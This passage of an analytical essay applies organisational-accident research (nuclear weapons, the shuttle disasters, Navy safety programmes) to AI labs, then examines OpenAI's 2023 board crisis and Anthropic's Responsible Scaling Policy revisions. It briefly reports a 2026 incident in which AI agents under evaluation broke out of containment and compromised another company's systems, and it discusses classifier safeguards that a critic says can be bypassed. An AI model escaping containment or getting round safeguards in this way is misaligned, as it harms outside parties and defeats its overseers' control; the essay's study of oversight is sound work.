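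Sagan asked what would have happened if the bomber had hit the base and a bomb had detonated fully. The radar would have gone silent, the sensors would have reported a nuclear explosion, and the bomber's crew could not have explained what had happened. All three sources would have pointed to a Soviet attack. Suppose that each source gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If they fail independently, all three do so on the same day once in a billion days (1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000). But if one crash can trigger all three, they fail together as often as such a crash happens. The Air Force had added the aircraft as a safeguard, but it created this danger. In a conference abstract with the same title as the book, *Limits of safety*, Sagan counts these "hidden common-mode failures" among the main limits on nuclear safety.

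Sagan also thought that a strong culture could make it harder to learn from such events. Military units isolated their members from civilian life and taught them intense loyalty, both of which high-reliability theory counts as advantages. But he found that loyal units also protected their reputations by keeping problems secret, dismissing outside experts and, in some cases, covering up their failures. The loyalty that Yudkowsky wanted for keeping dangerous research inside a project can therefore also hide evidence that the project is going wrong.

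The optimists can reply that the safeguards worked, since there has been no accidental nuclear war. Sagan answers that in several episodes individuals' common sense prevented disasters when the system would not have prevented them. The dispute is hard to settle because a theory that predicts an eventual accident, without giving a date, is almost impossible to refute. His more modest finding, that the arsenal had come closer to disaster than its safety record suggested, is better supported. Outsiders learned this only when they could read the files.

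### How NASA came to accept known dangers

NASA had a shared mission, much as an AI lab does. In 1961 President Kennedy told the agency to reach the Moon within the decade, and its staff saw themselves as part of a historic struggle with the Soviet Union. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) describes how, after the success of the Moon landings, staff came to think of NASA as a "perfect place". They also kept a can-do attitude that, when taken too far, made people reluctant to say that something could not be done. By the mid-1980s NASA was flying the space shuttle, still an experimental vehicle, on a tight budget and schedule as if it were routine transport.

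Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the design did not allow for any damage to them. When engineers first found that hot gas had eroded a ring, they decided the joint could tolerate it, and they treated further erosion as expected. After an unusually cold launch in January 1985, they found that gas had got past the first ring and reached the backup. They realised they needed data on how cold affected the rings, but gathering it never became a priority.

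On the evening before Challenger's launch in January 1986, forecasters predicted unprecedented cold, and engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended a delay. Thirty-four people at three sites discussed the recommendation by telephone, and a NASA manager asked the company, "when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's managers went off the line to confer, then overruled their engineers without giving them a vote. When a NASA official asked if anyone had anything to add, nobody spoke. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

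In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that managers had followed NASA's procedures and sincerely believed the launch was safe. She rejected the idea that they had knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance: people accept a departure from a safety standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure gradually becomes the new standard. Hiring people who care about safety does not protect against this, because those involved think they are being careful.

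A short run of successes is weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger was lost on the 25th launch. In 1989 a congressional research office put the shuttle's reliability at between 97 and 99%. If each flight had a 2% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was still 0.98^24, or about 62%, so a clean record was likely even at that level of risk.

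NASA repeated the pattern with insulating foam. The shuttle's designers had not expected foam to break off the fuel tank and hit the spacecraft, but it did so often enough that managers came to see it as a maintenance problem. In January 2003, a large piece struck Columbia's left wing during launch. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit. Managers cancelled one request because it had not gone through proper channels, and asked the engineers to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures, which they could not do without the pictures themselves. As before Challenger, NASA expected its engineers to prove that the flight was unsafe, when it should have required proof that it was safe. Columbia broke up during re-entry, and its seven astronauts died.

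NASA had told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at "the mere glimmer of a problem". That is essentially the deckhand's rule, but the board found that people did not behave that way. Safety officers attended the meetings about the foam and agreed with everyone else. Their offices depended on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check.

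Besides culture, the board blamed the loss of about 40% of the shuttle programme's purchasing power in a decade and NASA's rush to meet a deadline for the International Space Station. A less devoted workforce under the same pressure might have missed the foam too. But the board found that belief in the agency made its managers worse at taking criticism. Outside panels had warned of similar problems in 1990 and 1999, and NASA resisted changing, partly because its staff thought they had unique knowledge of how to launch people safely. A lab whose staff believe it is the most careful one in the field could easily react the same way.

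### What the safer organisations did differently

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the shuttle programme with organisations that had better records. One was Naval Reactors, which oversees the reactors on US Navy ships and had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Another was SUBSAFE, a flooding-prevention programme that the Navy set up after losing the submarine Thresher in 1963.

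These organisations differed from NASA in what their people agreed on. SUBSAFE's staff share a set of written requirements, and the Navy rarely grants exceptions. NASA also had written requirements, but its managers waived them more easily. Its people were united largely by a belief in NASA itself, which, unlike a written requirement, can't be checked against a submarine's hull or an O-ring.

Leaders at Naval Reactors ask for minority opinions, and if nobody offers one, management has to do the critical examination itself. On the Challenger call, by contrast, silence counted as consent. Reason (1997) argues in *Engineering a Safety Culture* that an organisation can learn about its weaknesses only if staff trust it enough to report their own mistakes. A lab's promise to applicants that they may speak up is therefore a poorer guide to its culture than what happened to the last person who did.

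The clearest difference was in who had the authority to refuse. In both Navy programmes, the people who own the safety requirements do not answer to managers responsible for cost and schedule. They are independent of the programme they check, though still part of the Navy. The Air Force goes further and uses a separate organisation, the Aerospace Corporation, to verify that its rockets are ready. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for launches with this check and 14.6% for commercial ones. The check may have contributed to the gap, but the rockets and customers also differed in other ways.

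Inspection helps much less when the inspector relies on the company. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the US aviation regulator, the FAA. FAA managers also overruled their own engineers' concerns, according to Barkett and colleagues.

Vaughan later studied air traffic control as a system that, in contrast to NASA, mostly gets things right. In *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, Vaughan (2023) returned to why organisations fail or recover. US controllers also have a safety margin, since they keep aircraft about five miles apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers have no such margin, and neither does a company racing a rival, because it could give up that margin to go faster.

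All these comparisons were made in hindsight. The board and the Berkeley group both chose their good examples for their safety records, so nobody knows how many organisations had the same habits and suffered a disaster anyway. Still, the differences fit the accounts of how each accident happened. In both shuttle accidents, people inside the organisation had doubts but had neither the standing to stop the flight nor anyone independent to turn to.

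### How far this carries over to AI labs

Crews on aircraft carriers and at nuclear reactors repeat operations they know well, while a lab training a frontier model is partly finding out what the model can do. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) listed stable technical processes among the features of high-reliability organisations. This fits Sørensen's finding that strong cultures lose their advantage in volatile industries. Carrier crews do adapt to new equipment, but gradually, starting with single aircraft and working up to a full deck over weeks. A lab can also test a new model in stages if it is willing to let rivals move ahead in the meantime.

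More repetitions also give stronger evidence that a routine is safe. A record of n successes and no failures rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above p, where (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For the million cable settings on Enterprise, p is about three in a million, so the crew had strong evidence that their routine worked. For a lab that has released ten frontier models without a catastrophe, p is about 26%, and this bound holds only if each model is no more dangerous than the last.

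The shuttle is the closer parallel to an AI lab. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed that engineers expect many anomalies on every flight of an experimental vehicle, so they do not see one more as a warning. AI researchers are in a similar position with models that behave oddly in tests. High-reliability methods should work better for the parts of a lab's work that repeat, such as controlling who can copy a model or running the same safety checks before every release.

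Barkett and colleagues make the fullest attempt so far to apply this research to AI developers. They argue that four conditions behind past disasters are all present at frontier labs:

- commercial pressure makes people arguing for caution carry the burden of proof;
- uneventful releases pass for evidence that the next, more capable model is safe;
- what safety teams know often fails to reach the people who decide on releases;
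- labs write, run and enforce most of their own safety tests.

They conclude that a lab could complete every safety procedure and still drift towards catastrophe. They cite as a warning sign a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of containment and compromised another company's live systems.

Barkett and colleagues' evidence is too weak to establish their conclusion. The incident shows that containment failed, but not that staff had gradually come to accept weaker containment. The researchers did not observe any lab from the inside, and they concede that resignations by safety researchers and revisions to safety policies could equally reflect organisations learning under difficult conditions. They also acknowledge that AI developers think about these dangers far more than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. That may help, but NASA lost Columbia even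 though its staff could draw on the lessons of Challenger.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which also applies accident research to AI, warns against treating culture as something a company can install. Its central point is that "culture is not an operating system". Culture affects which safety measures people see as possible and legitimate, but somebody still has to carry them out. By this reasoning, a shared mission could make a researcher willing to object to a release, but she also needs a procedure that can delay it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also draws on Perrow and Vaughan in its proposal for outside inspection.

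Barkett and colleagues suggest distinguishing learning from drift by comparing when a lab rewrites its safety rules with what happened just before. If the lab is learning, the changes should follow new information about risk. If it is drifting, they should follow moves by competitors, and the rules should become more permissive over time. Barkett and colleagues have not run this test, but the revision histories needed for it are public.

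## OpenAI, November 2023: staff unite against the board

Before both shuttle accidents, NASA's worried engineers had nobody independent to turn to, but OpenAI had a non-profit board that controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive without asking investors. In November 2023 the board dismissed him, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

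### How the board was meant to work

When OpenAI restructured in 2019 to raise capital, it left the non-profit's board in charge. OpenAI (2023) wrote that the board's fundamental responsibility was still to advance the mission and preserve the principles of the Charter. Most directors were independent and held no shares. Unlike investors and employees with shares, they did not stand to gain from a bigger deal or an earlier launch, so they could turn one down without losing money themselves.

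Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, later testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about this design, which was built to resist pressure from investors (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, also testified that a non-profit has no owners and that its directors owe their loyalty to its mission. One of their main jobs is to choose and assess the chief executive, and they may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. Schizer was a paid witness for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, but this part of his testimony describes ordinary non-profit practice.

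The board did not run the company, however. It relied on executives to tell it what they were doing, and if it dismissed the chief executive, it needed enough staff to keep working under a new one. Helen Toner, another director, has said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that nobody had expected the launch to matter much and that the underlying model had been available for about eight months. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* accepts her claim but doubts that Altman's failure to tell the board was misconduct, because nobody has produced a rule that he broke. If there was no such rule, the board had not made sure it would get the information it depended on.

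### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, four directors dismissed Altman. They were Toner, McCauley, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. They said Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for them to do their job, but gave no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman of the board, and he quit the company. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

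McCauley testified that directors soon heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup". Over the same weekend, the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever described the talks under oath in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He did not know who had made the first approach, but Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the directors. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. He said the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles, but he could not say what they were. Dario Amodei had once considered a merger the most likely way for OpenAI to keep its Charter's promise to a safer rival.

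On Sunday night the directors refused to bring Altman back and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to join them in a new research subsidiary.

The staff letter came out on Monday. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed it in full when nearly 500 people had signed. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They wrote that they might resign and move to Microsoft "imminently" unless every director resigned, the board appointed two new independent directors, and Altman and Brockman got their jobs back. Sutskever signed too, after publicly apologising for his part in Altman's dismissal.

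Pressure also came from outside the staff. Venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI looked into suing the board. Shear threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

On Tuesday 21 November the directors agreed to rehire Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, and D'Angelo remained a director. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined the board. Microsoft gained a non-voting board observer. In messages that OpenAI published afterwards, Altman told staff that the company had not lost a single employee and that they had stood firm for "each other, this company, and our mission".

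### Both sides appealed to the mission

When the directors announced the dismissal, they said that OpenAI's structure existed to advance its mission and that they remained fully committed to that mission. Three days later, the staff accused them of having "undermined our mission and company". The signatories also said the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

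According to an account that Sutskever broadly confirmed under oath, the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission, and Sutskever thought she had put it even more directly than that.

Toner's answer is hard to fault as a reading of the mission. Closing the company could, in some circumstances, serve humanity better than keeping it open. Sutskever agreed that he could imagine such circumstances, but said that the answer at that point was "definitely 'No'". The staff treated the company's survival as part of the mission, which is also reasonable for people who believe that AGI is coming anyway and that they are more careful than whoever would replace them.

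Microsoft's offer weakened Toner's argument in practice. If the staff had left together, they would have continued the same research at a company whose directors answer to shareholders, and the non-profit board would have controlled a lab with almost no staff. Closing a lab restrains AI development only if its people stop working or move somewhere more cautious, and the directors could not make either happen.

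### Why almost everyone signed

The letter is weaker evidence of a shared safety mission than its language suggests. The signatories mentioned safety once, to say that their work on it shaped global norms. They did not argue that Altman would handle dangerous AI better than another chief executive. But they said they had repeatedly asked the board for specific facts and never received written evidence, so they had not simply ignored the accusation against him.

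Some people who supported Altman's return had serious doubts about him. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, testified that she backed his return only because she feared OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and end up inside Microsoft, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, which quotes Business Insider. Murati supplied most or all of the screenshots that Sutskever gave the board as evidence against Altman, yet she championed the effort to bring him back. Both women seem to have acted more from a wish to keep the organisation together than from trust in its leader.

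Employees also had a financial reason to want a quick settlement. OpenAI had been preparing to let them sell shares to investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, in a deal that press reports said valued the company at about $86 billion. At that valuation, a 0.01% stake was worth $8.6 million. Thrive was also leading investors' efforts to bring Altman back. But carrying out the threat to leave would have wrecked the value of the employees' shares, so a financial motive explains a bluff better than a real intention to go. Money did not decide everyone's behaviour, since Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman despite owning a stake. He later testified that he had not been worried that weekend about losing it. His stake was worth about $7 billion by May 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

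Microsoft's job offers made the threat to leave believable, so the board had to take the letter seriously. OpenAI's researchers could easily have found work individually, and the chief executive of the software company Salesforce publicly offered to match their salaries. But Microsoft's offers would have let them leave as a group and keep working with the same colleagues under the same leaders. The offers do not explain why so many people wanted Altman back.

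Personal loyalty probably explains some of the staff's unity. Altman's message thanked three researchers for having "rejoined", so they had apparently resigned during the crisis. That is a stronger sign of commitment than signing the letter, which said only that signatories "may choose to resign". According to the Irish Times, the directors were ready to test whether staff would leave, but nobody found out how many would have.

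Pressure from colleagues is harder to measure. People familiar with the events told reporters that staff had pressed Sutskever all weekend to change sides. Toner gave her own explanation in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). *OpenAI Helen Toner speaks* summarises her as saying that employees heard they had to choose between Altman's return with full control and the company's destruction, and that many were afraid to cross him. Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November* quotes her as saying that people who had had terrible experiences feared Altman would make their lives miserable if he stayed in power. Her account is hard to verify because this kind of fear leaves little evidence, and she was defending her own decision.

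It is hard to tell from 97% support how many people were convinced. Suppose that 40 of a company's 100 employees sign a letter because they agree with its demands. Another 30 will sign once 40 others have, because they don't want to be left behind in a collapsing company. A further 27 will sign once there are 70 names, and three never will. The letter ends up with 97 signatures, although only 40 people signed out of conviction. If only 39 had been convinced, it would have stopped at 39 signatures. The OpenAI letter grew from nearly 500 names to 747 within a day, which fits this pattern, but some people may have signed later because they heard about it late.

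The directors' silence strengthened all these motives. They had asked employees to accept the loss of a successful leader and given only a one-sentence explanation. Employees who distrusted Altman therefore had no evidence from the board to persuade colleagues who trusted him. The most likely explanation for the near-unanimity is that the board made no public case while Microsoft offered everyone a job, which made OpenAI's collapse look both likely and avoidable. Belief in the mission gave some people another reason to prevent that collapse, and everyone could cite the mission as a respectable reason for doing so. Nobody has published a survey of the signatories that could separate these motives.

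### What the board knew

The directors had more evidence than they revealed. Before the dismissal, Sutskever had sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo. He wrote at the start that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying" and that he set his executives against one another. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but had thought it impossible until enough of Altman's allies left the board. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared leaks, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

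This secrecy let the directors act but left them badly prepared to defend their decision. Most of Sutskever's evidence came from Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive, so publishing it would probably have exposed her. Much of it was also second-hand, and Sutskever did not contact several people whose experiences he described. He had written about Altman's position on a safety review for a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, but conceded in his deposition that he had not really known what it was. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

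He had not foreseen the revolt either. He had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way", and he blamed the rushed process on the directors' inexperience. The law firm WilmerHale reached a similar conclusion in a review for OpenAI's new board, after reading more than 30,000 documents and conducting dozens of interviews. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board had expected its decision to calm internal management problems, and had not warned key stakeholders or given Altman a chance to respond. The lawyers judged that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

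WilmerHale also found that the board fired Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI never published the full report, and the board that released the summary had already endorsed Altman. But Toner also testified that ChatGPT's safety had not been the main worry.

The directors were therefore seeking a chief executive whose word they could rely on, not trying to stop a dangerous model. McCauley linked this to safety by saying that the stakes were "going to get a lot higher". A board that cannot believe what it hears about safety reviews will not know when to stop a launch, so the episode tested oversight, which restraint requires, rather than restraint itself.

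### Musk's lawsuit

Most of the sworn testimony about these events comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which he argued that Altman and Brockman had abandoned a charitable mission to enrich insiders. He asked the court to award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust and to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). He also wanted Altman and Brockman removed. As the founder of xAI, he had a commercial interest in damaging OpenAI.

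At the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, former colleagues described Altman much as the memo had. Murati said that he told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). McCauley spoke of a "culture of lying". Altman blamed misunderstandings and told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board", as ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports. Agreement among several witnesses is better evidence than a single memo, but the accounts are not fully independent, since Sutskever had relied heavily on Murati.

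The court never decided who was right, so the outcome does not vindicate Altman's treatment of the board or OpenAI's claim to have kept its mission. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors deliberated for about two hours and found on 18 May that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The testimony is still useful because witnesses gave it under oath, and some of it undermined the side that called them. Campbell, for instance, was Musk's witness but said that xAI probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI.

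### A veto for the staff

The directors kept their legal authority throughout the five days but lost the ability to use it, because they could not replace 747 people and no faction inside the company would work under someone else. If a third of the researchers had been willing to stay, the board might have kept a smaller, slower lab going while it made its case. In the model by Landier and colleagues, employees who can withhold effort force a leader to heed the evidence. At OpenAI, employees used the same power to protect a leader from the directors responsible for checking him, before either side had seen all the evidence.

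The new directors added some safeguards, including an anonymous whistleblower hotline and a committee on the mission. But Campbell testified that she worried they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the people they replaced. OpenAI completed its conversion to a for-profit company in October 2025. No one can know whether the old board would have prevented that, and the need for capital would have pushed OpenAI toward conversion anyway.

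In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed that a lab's employees can overrule its board within days if they act together. By threatening to quit, employees could also block a launch they thought unsafe, and executives would find the threat just as hard to resist. In this case the threat worked against oversight, because the staff had united to keep the company and its leader. A safety board can restrain a lab only if enough employees are willing to stay when it dismisses someone they admire, and that is less likely when their mission includes trust in the chief executive.

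## Anthropic's limits on itself, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI's directors tried to restrain their chief executive during a crisis, for reasons most of the staff had never heard. Anthropic set limits on itself in advance, some in writing and some only in conversation. By the end of 2026 it had dropped the limits most likely to make it fall behind other labs, but had kept or added several that mainly required money and effort.

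### Withholding Claude in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, several months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In a March 2023 essay on its approach to AI safety, the company said it had chosen to use the model for safety research instead of offering it to the public. It wanted to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, since research meant to improve safety could speed the deployment of dangerous systems. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

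Any estimate of the commercial cost is a guess about what would have happened otherwise. Claude could have caught on as ChatGPT did and made Anthropic the company that the public associates with AI, which would be worth many billions of dollars. But a trained model still has to be turned into a product, and an unknown start-up might have struggled to find users or the computing power to serve them. According to Altman, even OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT's launch to matter much, so Anthropic's leaders may not have realised how much was at stake.

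The decision is still good evidence for the safety argument, because Anthropic gave up both revenue and a chance to lead. But its mission may not fully explain the decision. Google, which had no comparable mission, also kept its conversational model LaMDA from general release in 2022, so ordinary caution about an unreliable product may have played a part. OpenAI then started the chatbot boom anyway, just over half a year after Anthropic had trained Claude. Anyone at Anthropic who believed that holding back only changes who releases first could take this as confirmation.

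### Staying near the frontier

Dario Amodei had doubts about building AI before Anthropic existed. Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when he began working on AI's risks in 2016, he faced the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He decided that the danger depended heavily on the choices of the people who built the technology.

In its 2023 essay, Anthropic described the dilemma that follows from this answer. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety techniques work only on large models, so a lab far behind the frontier cannot study them. But building such models may speed up the race. Several people outside the company understood that Anthropic had settled on a compromise of building the best models it could in private and releasing only second-best ones.

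After talking to Amodei, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, believed this was a commitment. Critics of the company report that another early investor, Nishad Singh, a former executive at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had the same impression. The writer Gwern Branwen has described a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022, from which he concluded that Anthropic would wait for someone else to raise the standard of public models before catching up.

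The first two public versions of Claude fitted this description, and Claude 2 was weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. In March 2024, however, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as an advance on the frontier. It regularly did the same with later releases. Critics complain that the company never acknowledged a change of policy. When one critic raised this with Anthropic employees, some replied that staying behind the frontier had been a strategic priority at the time, but never an explicit commitment. Others agreed that it was odd.

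The critics rely on memories of private conversations, and the listeners may have influenced one another. Still, similar accounts from several people make a simple misunderstanding less likely. Amodei may have changed his mind as the market changed, or he may have spoken loosely to people whose support he wanted. In either case, investors relied on a limit they could not enforce.

Zarkesh (2026) writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research (work that makes models more powerful) at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team, joined in October 2024 and left around August 2026, so he could have seen only the last of these changes first-hand. He describes the company's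 attitude and cites no formal decision.

### How the pause commitment worked in 2023

Before Claude 3 came out, Anthropic adopted another kind of limit. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, tied what the company could train and release to the safeguards it had in place, almost regardless of what rivals did (Anthropic, 2023).

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It put its existing models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 (ASL-3) if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance with biological weapons, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and act on its own. "Catastrophic" meant something like thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that would not have happened without the model.

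The commitment worked in steps:

1. Anthropic would test for the next level's dangerous capabilities every three months. It would also test whenever a model's effective compute (the computing power behind it, adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold.
2. If a test gave a warning and Anthropic already had the next level's safeguards against theft and escape, it would switch them on and carry on training.
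3. If it lacked those safeguards, it would stop training and investigate.
4. If the test proved too cautious, Anthropic could write a better one, amend the policy and resume. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay on hold until the safeguards existed.
5. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would immediately lock access to its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and consider deleting them.

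Anthropic meant its tests to give a warning well before a model became dangerous, with a sixfold buffer in effective compute. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units, so the warning should come at 100. In the worst case, a test at 99 units finds nothing and Anthropic tests again only when effective compute has grown fourfold, to 396 units, which is still well short of 600.

Releasing an ASL-3 model also required that world-class experts try and fail to extract dangerous help from it. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It allowed for loosening the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In a footnote, it added that other companies' dangerous models would not justify dangerous models of its own.

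A written rule like this depends less on a shared mission than trust in leaders does. A researcher can see when work has to stop without relying on an executive's judgment about timing, like the deckhand who may suspend flying on an aircraft carrier. The rule's weakness was that the board could amend it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic's public statements did little to stress this. When it announced the policy, the company wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, it said that it would not deploy a dangerous system or train more powerful ones until it had certain safeguards.

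### The first real test

By 2025 Anthropic could no longer make a strong case that its models gave little help to someone building a biological weapon, though it could not show that they gave much help either. That May it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution (Anthropic, 2026). They included classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers.

Holden Karnofsky has given the fullest inside account. He helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, which evaluates AI models, and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy. He is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that without something like the RSP, Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to misuse as it did. The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and customers suffered when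 classifiers blocked harmless requests. Because everyone knew that the company had publicly declared this goal, anyone who endangered it met resistance. This is the mechanism that the safety argument predicts, though Anthropic gave up money and effort and did not have to stop training.

A critic commented on Karnofsky's post that people could still get around the safeguards of essentially any model with about ten hours' work, though he admitted he had not looked into it for long.

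Security went less well. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended the policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. Anthropic called the revision minor. Karnofsky writes that some people had believed the company was trying to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic had improved its security, but it also weakened the requirements in the same month that it declared the standard active.

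### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by calling itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards are in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that language. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

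Anthropic commits to keeping its ASL-3 protections. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and whether the benefits justify the risks, and maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it says are not hard commitments. It only recommends the stricter measures to the industry, such as a strong argument that the most capable models will not cause a catastrophe, and security that could keep out government hackers.

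Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that could double the pace of AI progress, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Anthropic will then wait until it can show that the catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead first. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and Anthropic will match their precautions before continuing. These promises mainly cover cases where Anthropic could delay without losing its position, as one would expect from the belief that it is better for Anthropic to lead.

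Williams and Freund, of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the practical change was smaller than it looked. They point out that the second version of the policy had greatly widened the emergency exception, so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic therefore went from strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals did not match them to looser safeguards that it will tighten if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead.

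Williams and Freund still see a loss, because breaking the old promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, and keeping it would have been a credible sign of danger. They expect much less reaction to a report in which Anthropic admits that the risk is unacceptable and releases the model anyway.

The change also moved the burden of proof, which was important in both shuttle accidents. Under the original rule, a warning stopped training unless Anthropic had the safeguards. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risks are acceptable. They need approval from the board and the Trust only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the dangers that other companies' models already pose. The chief executive also has to keep up with competitors, which creates a conflict of interest that the US Navy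 avoided by putting people outside the programme in charge of its safety requirements.

### Why Anthropic changed the policy

In the new policy, Anthropic blames a collective action problem, arguing that if a careful lab stops while others continue, the labs with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. In the announcement, it adds that its tests cannot show clearly when a model has crossed a threshold and that American politics has turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. It also argues that a single company may be unable to meet the strictest security standards, citing the think tank RAND's judgement that the highest one is "currently not possible". Firstpost reports that Anthropic's statement to *Business Insider* mentioned "heightened competition".

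The collective action argument depends on how rivals respond. Suppose Anthropic's models carry a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe next year and a less careful rival's carry a 3% chance, for a combined risk of about 4%. If Anthropic stops and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 3%. Stopping makes the world more dangerous only if it raises the rival's risk by more than about a third, perhaps because the rival gains customers and money or has less safety research to draw on. That could happen, but Anthropic asserts the effect in its policy without estimating its size.

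Karnofsky puts more weight on the old rule's effect inside the company. He writes that if Anthropic had found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the rule would have forced it to stop or slow down, potentially for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the temptation. He also expected that a unilateral pause in the current political climate would make the company look deluded and help its competitors raise money and recruit.

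This is a reasonable argument for changing the rule, but also an uncomfortable admission. If staff who fear catastrophe feel strong pressure to conclude that a model is safe when the alternative is falling behind, the same pressure could affect their judgement about whether to keep the rule.

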